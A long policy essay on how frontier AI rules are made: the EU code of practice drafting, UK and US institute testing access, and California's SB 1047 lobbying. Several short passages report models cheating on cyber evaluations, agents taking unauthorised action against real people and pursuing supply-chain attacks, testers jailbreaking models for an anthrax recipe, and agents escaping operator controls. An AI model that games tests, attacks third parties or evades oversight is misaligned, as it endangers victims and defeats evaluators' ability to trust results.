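No study has yet traced every step from the evidence in a comment to a changed legal duty in a frontier AI rule. Tran and colleagues could not attempt this because many of the consultations in their collection had not led to regulation. A researcher would need a published draft, dated submissions and a final text with specific obligations, as Fan and Yao had for the EPA, but a request for information usually provides only the submissions.

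## How the EU wrote its code of practice with companies and civil society

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code between October 2024 and July 2025, using comments from about 1,000 participants. They published three drafts and gave reasons for many of their changes, so readers can follow a single provision from one version to the next. Outsiders could not do that with the American consultations on open models and the AI Action Plan.

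### What the Act left open

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These rules require companies whose models carry "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It does not specify which dangers a company must test for, or when someone outside the company must do the testing.

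Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave this to a code. Testing methods change quickly, and officials can update a code faster than the European Parliament and 27 governments can amend a law. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, adds a political reason. The campaigners write that, after heavy lobbying, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties in a 36-hour session in December 2023 and moved important safeguards into a voluntary code.

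Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies, while one that refuses must convince the Commission by other adequate means. The Commission promised signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing does not guarantee compliance, however. The experts warned in the preamble to the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that following the code would not be conclusive evidence of it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

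### Chairs, working groups and workshops

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a consultation that drew 427 submissions by September. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission. Other totals differ because they cover different things. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 approved organisations. In its closing message, available in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts.

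The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should organise themselves to manage them. The AI Office chose people without financial interests in the industry, but several had already influenced frontier AI policy elsewhere, and some came with well-developed views on which risks mattered most. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. Rishi Bommasani helped write California's expert report while he worked on the code. Markus Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper that informed much of the focus at Bletchley.

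After each draft, participants could send written comments through an online survey and attend working-group meetings. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The chairs presented their work to experts from the member states and to members of the European Parliament, then revised the text. They received 354 written responses to the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The second draft came out only three weeks after the deadline for those comments, and the chairs admitted that they had time mostly to clarify the text and add detail.

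| Version | Published | Time for comments | Listed systemic risks | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 14 days | Six, including large-scale discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 27 days, over Christmas | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise |
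| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days | Four, without discrimination | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | The same four | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or no evaluator can be found |

### How discrimination left the list of systemic risks

Companies have to assess every risk on the code's list of systemic risks. The first draft listed cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies "may" also identify others, such as mass invasions of privacy. The chairs asked participants what should make a risk systemic and how the code should treat sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images.

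In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs merged the risk of automated research into that of loss of human oversight, leaving five risks on the list. Their selection criteria included that a risk should appear in major international frameworks and that a developer should be able to assess it meaningfully in its own model. They kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination arising from a model's own tendencies, excluding deliberate misuse. They said they wanted a clear list to start from, with flexibility to add risks later.

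The first draft already separated mandatory risks from an optional group, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates this split to the second draft. The second draft slightly strengthened the optional group by having companies "commit to considering" privacy, surveillance and intimate images, but they still did not have to treat any of these as systemic risks.

Google and Microsoft then asked for discrimination to be moved to the group of risks with weaker requirements. They used identical wording in confidential papers sent to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained. The chairs made the change in the third draft, which would require a company to examine discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

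That phrase comes from the Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, this excludes discrimination, because a small, old model can also reject job applicants unfairly. But the same definition covers foreseeable harm to fundamental rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) also cites recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which names bias, discrimination and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risk.

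In a joint letter that CDT (2025) published in March, civil-society groups warned that a code that listed risks to rights only for information could not serve as a model for later standards. They also noted that an earlier edition of the international AI safety report, chaired by Bengio, had recognised that general-purpose AI poses such risks. Eight current and former MEPs expressed "great concern" to the Commission.

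The timing suggests that the companies influenced this change, because they made a specific request after the second draft and the chairs granted it in the third. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but not why the chairs agreed. The chairs' own criteria already favoured risks that a developer could assess in its model, while discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses the model. The Act covers many of those uses in separate rules for high-risk systems.

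In 2026 the EU postponed those separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until the duties apply, they are a weaker reason to take discrimination off the list.

The final text kept the four risks from the third draft: cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks under broad headings, including fundamental rights. They initially decide whether a harm qualifies, but the AI Office can challenge their decision.

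### When outsiders test a model

The chairs recorded who had made which requests about independent testing. Under the first draft, companies would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs asked participants who should count as an expert and when testing might be unnecessary.

Developers told the chairs that there were too few qualified evaluators, that some assessments would be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a system of prior approval in practice. Other participants wanted strict, mandatory testing before release. Everyone wanted a clearer definition of a suitable assessor.

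In the second draft, the chairs added that definition and gave developers most of the flexibility they wanted. A company would need an outside assessor for a given risk only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody, it could use its own staff and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's advice if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. The chairs wrote that they had designed these limits to address the developers' concerns, and that the limits fitted their reading of the Act.

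The second draft required more of companies after they released a model. A company would give independent researchers access within 30 days of a request, let them publish 60 days after notifying it of their findings, and protect good-faith research from legal action. Few participants had objected to the shorter version in the first draft, but the added detail drew protests. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, industry lobbyists argued that "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice. They preferred options such as rewards for people who report flaws. The paper's wording on copyright closely matches phrases that Corporate Europe Observatory quotes from Google and Microsoft, so it may come from one of them or from a common source.

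The requirement stayed in the code despite this opposition, and from the third draft onwards outside evaluation before release was the default. Under the final text, a company can skip it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards, but it sets the criteria for selecting them. Developers therefore got exceptions and control over selection, but they must justify skipping the testing that other groups wanted to make mandatory.

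Several smaller changes can also be traced:

- **Reports to the AI Office.** Under the first draft, a company's safety report to the AI Office had to match the one it used internally. Some participants warned that company lawyers might then demand strict approval before staff could study systemic risks. The chairs dropped the rule and asked companies to explain the reasoning behind their decisions.
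- **Near misses.** Companies would have reported near misses under the first draft, but the second only encouraged them to. The chairs presented this as an addition that resolved an inconsistency, although it weakened the duty.
- **Reviews of safety frameworks.** The chairs first proposed annual reviews, then six-monthly ones. The lobbyists who wrote the German paper called six-monthly reviews a waste of safety staff's time, and the final text returned to a yearly review, or an earlier one if a company has reason to doubt its framework.
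- **Performance indicators.** The second draft contained many numerical targets, which the same lobbyists wanted to make more flexible. The indicators are absent from the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that developers had far better access than everyone else. The developers' workshops were open to fifteen American companies, nearly half of those on the reported invitation list, and to European firms such as Mistral, but not to the other 350 or so organisations. In the general meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted for their favourites, and officials usually considered the top ten. The group says participants could not unmute themselves or submit comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation ARTICLE 19 said there was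 no chat function, so people could react to other speakers only with emojis.

Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to van der Geest, the organisers said only minor changes were possible. The European Writers' Council complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure". Many groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. Reporters Without Borders walked out, while others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them.

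The Commission also drew suspicion for the consultants it hired to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several developers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had the largest technology companies among its paying members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be problematic from a democratic point of view. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments, so they could have affected which arguments the chairs noticed even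 without writing any of the code.

Complaints grew as the process neared its end. Participants sent their last comments on 30 March 2025, and the chairs then worked on the final text without publishing another draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access during those months. The US government also pressed the Commission to change course, and Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU had sent a letter opposing the code.

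The chairs and the Commission defended the process mainly by pointing to its openness. The chairs said they were independent and promised to make the work as transparent and accessible as possible. The Commission said officials had taken minutes at the developers' workshops and would share them with all participants, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it never shared them. With the third draft, the European Commission (2025) also planned workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

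The separate workshops are fairly easy to justify. Developers would have to apply the code, and they knew things about their models that nobody else involved knew. The Act also gives them a distinct role. It says the AI Office may invite model providers to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not made civil society's involvement mandatory. Withholding the minutes is much harder to justify, because other participants could not correct technical claims they had never heard, and publishing the minutes would have taken almost no effort.

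Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, relied partly on anonymous interviews, but the successive drafts support much of its account. Its general charge that the code was diluted is too simple, however. The drafters moved discrimination to a weaker category and changed many copyright duties to "reasonable efforts", but they kept outside testing. In their later paper, Gardhouse and her co-authors write that the code demands extensive measures against misuse, to which the Act gives relatively little attention. One co-author, Oueslati, had criticised the drafting in June 2025.

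### Industry's opposite complaint, and who signed

Developers made the opposite complaint about the process and the text. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and the lobbyists' German paper objected that several commitments covered whole AI systems when the code should deal only with models. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded in February by promising that the code would not create "any extra burden".

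The companies had leverage because they could refuse to sign. A civil-society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke", so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Most of the leading Western developers signed the final text.

| Decision | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others |
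| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, in August 2025. Meta declined to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must find its own way to show that it does. The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, because it signed only the safety and security chapter. That choice fits what a non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, that industry resisted outside evaluation much less than it resisted the copyright rules.

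Legislators were less divided over the final text. The co-chairs of the European Parliament's AI Act working group endorsed it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025).

### Enforcement and revision since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. It said that, until then, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully carried out the code as acting in good faith. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The later deadline helps few frontier developers, because today's leading models all came out after August 2025.

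The AI Office also reviews the code and can encourage updates as the technology changes. It chairs a taskforce where signatories can discuss how to apply the code, but civil-society groups are not automatically included. If the taskforce's discussions influence a revision, developers will again have a way to shape the code that other groups lack, unless the AI Office opens the revision to everyone, as it did with the first three drafts.

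On 19 February 2026, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after an MEP complained that the code lets companies leave out information on energy use that the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). Meta, by contrast, says the code requires more than the law. Both could be right about different provisions. The Ombudsman can ask the Commission for explanations and recommend changes, but cannot rewrite the code.

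### The standards that may replace the code

The drafters meant the code to serve only until Europe has technical standards for general-purpose models. Following an official European standard gives a company a stronger legal benefit than signing the code, because the law presumes that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. Groups that won changes during the drafting may therefore have to defend them again in the standards bodies.

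JTC 21, the committee that writes European AI standards, belongs to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Experts usually join through their national standards body. Participation is open in principle, but it requires years of technical meetings and often membership fees, which large companies can afford more easily than charities. Only 9% of the committee's members came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). The EU helps fund a few organisations that represent consumers and workers, but the national bodies hold the votes.

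Companies can also work through the international bodies ISO and IEC and then press Europe to adopt the resulting standards. Corporate Europe Observatory warned that these standards often conflict with the Act, and that a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the international group on AI. Anyone could read the drafts of the code for free and see the chairs' reasons for many changes, but outsiders usually find it harder to follow a standard while experts are writing it. In 2026 the Ombudsman was examining how the Commission ensures that AI standards are developed transparently and accountably, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

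## Testing access and recruited experts as sources of government knowledge

The European code's drafters had to rely largely on what developers told them. Britain and the United States can check some developers' claims, because each has an institute that tests models before release and employs people who used to build them. Companies and officials agree the terms of this testing in private, and the public sees only some of the results.

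### From a promise to working agreements

Rishi Sunak announced the first arrangement on 12 June 2023. According to the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. "Priority" access could mean being first in line after a model's release. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted a week later that it was unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share.

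Testing before release had begun by February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's own index of its work. Later agreements were more specific.

| Date | Government body | Companies | Published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release |
| 2025 | UK government | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere | Broad memoranda that include a commitment to work with AISI |
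| December 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind | Shared data, joint publications and research |
| May 2026 | AISI | Microsoft | Tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on society's resilience |
| May 2026 | US institute | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Tests before and after release, with reduced safeguards if the developer agrees |

The British agreements are voluntary. The American memoranda of 2024 were not legally binding either (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

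### What testers receive and what they find

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may lack the knowledge, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. To find out which, testers need a version without safeguards, as the UK government suggested in its 2023 guidance.

Developers have provided some of this access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" for the British and American testers. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had supplied them with prototype safeguards, models with the protections removed, and the scores its screening software assigned to suspicious requests. Its staff spoke to the testers daily at critical stages.

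The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, shows how testing can serve both purposes. Four testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The testers pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

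Testing access gives officials knowledge that a consultation could hardly provide, since a company with something to sell could truthfully mention only the improvements in its safeguards. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, showed that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

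Good access doesn't guarantee a reliable result. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It also found that models looked more capable when testers let them use more computing power, so a low limit can make a dangerous model seem safe. Testing time matters too, and some outside reviewers get less than a week before release, or no access at all, while others get more than 20 working days.

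Testing can also cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they depend on. AISI tightened the security of its tests, but such an accident gives developers a defensible reason to limit what they share.

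### What the public gets to see

techUK (2024) reported in February that AISI would not disclose detailed test results or methods, because people could use them to manipulate the tests. By December 2025, the institute was publishing combined results for more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). These results show the direction of the whole industry, but customers can't use them to identify the weakest product.

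AISI also publishes some findings about named models. It released its results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. That September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only weeks before, so AISI was willing to publish an unfavorable finding about a company whose cooperation it needed.

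Still, readers can't tell what AISI has left out, or whether a company asked it to. Staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how to extract an anthrax recipe would help attackers, but it means Parliament and outside researchers have to take much of the institute's advice on trust.

### The American institute's changing mandate

The US AI Safety Institute started work in February 2024 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. President Biden's executive order had asked for standards for AI safety and security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that August to give the institute access to their major new models. By the end of the year, it had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1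 jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and narrowed its emphasis to national security. The title of NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reflects the change. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence"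 instead of "artificial intelligence".

The American institute, CAISI, has far less money than Britain's AISI. A Bloomberg column carried by Mint in September 2026 put AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and CAISI's at $10 million. But the American government has more power over the developers, nearly all of which are in the United States, and it used some of that power in autumn 2026.

### Who can withdraw access

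On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The stated reason, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, was to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

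The practical effect is less clear than the headlines suggested. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to American organisations. But Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. An American official said it had been policy for the US to review every new frontier model first. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's description of the request as a change of policy, unless earlier American reviews had finished in time for the British to start theirs.

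In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident about access but said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

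AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so its access depends on the goodwill of the companies and the US government. The Commons business committee found in November 2026 that evaluators had no guaranteed access, and wanted the law to require developers of high-risk systems to provide it. The EU's AI Office already has the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market.

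A British statute would define a company's obligations to AISI once it sells a model in Britain. It would have much less effect on a model the company keeps in the United States, and possibly none if American law forbade sharing it. Voluntary cooperation also gives testers things that are hard to specify in legislation, such as an engineer's frank explanation of why a safeguard failed, whereas a company facing a legal demand may have a lawyer respond instead.

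### From test results to best practice

AISI presented its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as data for decision-makers, not as policy recommendations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* likewise calls it a shared evidence base for government. Some of the institute's advice reaches politicians more directly, such as the letter on losing control of AI that Andy Burnham read to committee chairs in November 2026.

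On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said how developers' practices needed to change. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems. Risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps in training and evaluation.

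This criticism applies to the arrangement AISI itself depends on. A test shortly before release can protect customers, but it comes too late if an agent attacks somebody's computers during training or in the developer's own trials. To address that risk, a government has to influence what companies do inside their laboratories, where it has even less access.

Monitoring is one area where the AI Security Institute (AISI) believes best practice can help. Its *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This lets them step in when the system makes a mistake or attempts something unauthorised. AISI warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops. It has some knowledge of how companies' monitors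 perform because its staff tested several by attacking them. They described early lessons in July 2026. This testing is probably the clearest path from private access to public guidance, though AISI has not said which test led to which piece of advice.

AISI plans to develop the practices with developers, other governments and technical bodies including CAISSI, and hopes the results will later inform formal technical standards. It wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The UK government had said much the same of its 42 practices three years earlier.

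The disclaimer is accurate about AISI's powers, but a future regulator looking for a reasonable standard would probably start with one the industry had already helped write. If Parliament creates the regulator that MPs proposed in November, the companies working with AISI now will have influenced its rules before there is a bill to lobby over. Rights groups and unions have no comparable position. AISI's invitation extends to "others" besides developers, but the institute limited a 2024 conference on safety frameworks to invited companies and researchers. In early 2025, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at AISI gave developers an overview of emerging practice in such frameworks.

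The American institute took a similar approach in October 2026, when it and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent escapes its operator's controls during training or testing. The practices include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before work resumes and notifying the government. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the institute drew on its own tests of frontier models. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the text.

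Institutes also compare methods with one another. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul of a network of nine countries and the EU. The network had just completed its first shared guidance on testing. Industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended.

### Staff from laboratories and non-profits

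This testing requires people who understand the models, and few of them were civil servants in 2023. The AI Security Institute said in an early description of itself that it had recruited more than 30 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. By September 2026 it had more than 100, according to the Bloomberg column. Some came from AI companies, universities and safety organisations, many of them taking a pay cut, and others came from the intelligence agencies.

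Experts also move between governments. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to transfer staff and to share research and access to models. That month the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC and a former adviser to the British taskforce, as its head of AI safety.

AISI also pays experts it does not employ. It has offered grants of up to £200,000 to researchers in academia, industry and civil society. In February 2026, its Alignment Project announced 60 research projects, with total funding of £27 million from AISI and its partners.

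In the United States, philanthropists paid for some of the government's expertise. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. It funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technologists in government. Critics said the network pushed policymakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as discrimination. They also worried that strict licensing, which some people in the network favoured, would protect the leading developers from competition. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to the president of one of those developers, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Politico had made a similar case about Sunak's advisers a month earlier.

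Supporters of these programmes replied that governments had no other ready source of the skills. Congress had few technical staff and could not match industry salaries, so they argued that an expert fellow was better than nobody. This was a reasonable answer to a shortage in 2023, but it doesn't address the criticism about priorities. A foundation that pays for specialists in catastrophic risk makes it easier for an office to work on that subject, even if it never tells a fellow what to think.

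Britain has since shown that a government can pay recruited experts itself. This removes the dependence on a donor, but it doesn't change where the experts learned which problems matter. Most people who know how to test a model for biological risks learned at companies and non-profits concerned about those risks.

AISI's priorities did narrow. In 2023 the government said the institute would examine bias and disinformation alongside extreme risks. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A different government made that decision, when the US government had turned against work on bias, though the critics could still see it as confirmation. AISI has continued to study fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, political information and productivity at work, so its agenda extends beyond catastrophic risks.

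People also leave government for AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft that October, 15 months after he left office. Britain's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government for them until he had been out of office for two years. Such moves give companies knowledge of how officials think, but they don't show that either person favoured a future employer while in office.

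### What independent groups can do without access

Even without access to a model, outsiders can learn a good deal from documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' safety frameworks. It also records that 20 companies had by then joined the Seoul commitments, so eight had apparently not published a framework ten months after the deadline.

Outsiders can also test models that are already public. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has released much of its testing software, and it describes its Engineering Playbook as a guide for anyone from a single researcher to an organisation building its own version of the institute. Models with published weights are especially useful because researchers can retrain them or remove their safeguards without asking permission. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber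 tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An independent laboratory with enough computing power could therefore study abilities close to the frontier, but it would be months behind the leading companies.

Unions and charities can also document harms that arise in everyday use, which government testers may miss because they usually test models before public release.

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model or check a company's account of its training and internal safeguards. They can point out that a framework promises too little, but they can rarely show that a company broke it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in September 2026 that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, and recommended METR. The Bloomberg column questioned METR's independence and argued for AISI, which has no commercial interest in the result. Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of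 Microsoft AI, told the columnist that evaluators should be diverse and that AISI would be a good candidate.

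## Lobbying and bargaining over frontier AI laws

Companies have more reason to lobby over a statute than over a code of practice or a testing institute's request for access to their models, because they can't opt out of a statute. Legislators can drop a proposed duty in return for support or weaker opposition. California has an unusually full public record of this bargaining. Its legislature passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

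### SB 1047 and its opponents

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 with three non-profit sponsors: the youth group Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risks. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to draft it. Civil society therefore had a part in the bill from the start, while nobody has documented such an early role for it in any of the voluntary commitments.

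The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety framework and the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

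Fortune (2024) reported in July that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Its critics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Because Meta published its models' weights, it could not shut down copies that others had downloaded, but the final bill required developers to shut down only models they still controlled.

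Civil society was also divided. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, argued in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would harm open-source developers and leave a few large companies in control of AI.

Some of the lobbying was misleading. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator presented the bill as a way for the market leaders to keep out start-ups, but no Big Tech company had publicly supported it, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Wiener called a claim that developers could go to jail "categorically false". But the bill applied the penalty for perjury to false statements about compliance until legislators removed that provision in August.

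Meta, Microsoft and Google also said little in their letters about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google declined to comment on those protections. A company may not want to argue in public that its staff should keep quiet about dangers, so published letters probably understate some objections.

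### The amendments of August 2024

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it opposed the current text but would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted. Its alternative had three parts:

- Companies would publish a safety framework and choose its contents.
- Before any disaster, the state would mainly check that companies had a framework and were honest about it.
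- If a catastrophe happened and a poor framework had contributed to it, the company would share liability.

Anthropic argued that officials could easily prescribe the wrong measures because nobody yet knew the best ones. The company had spent months on its own framework and still found many ambiguities when first applying it to a product.

Wiener announced amendments on 15 August. Calvin, writing on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, so readers can compare them with the company's letter.

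| Anthropic's request | Result in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Adopted, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
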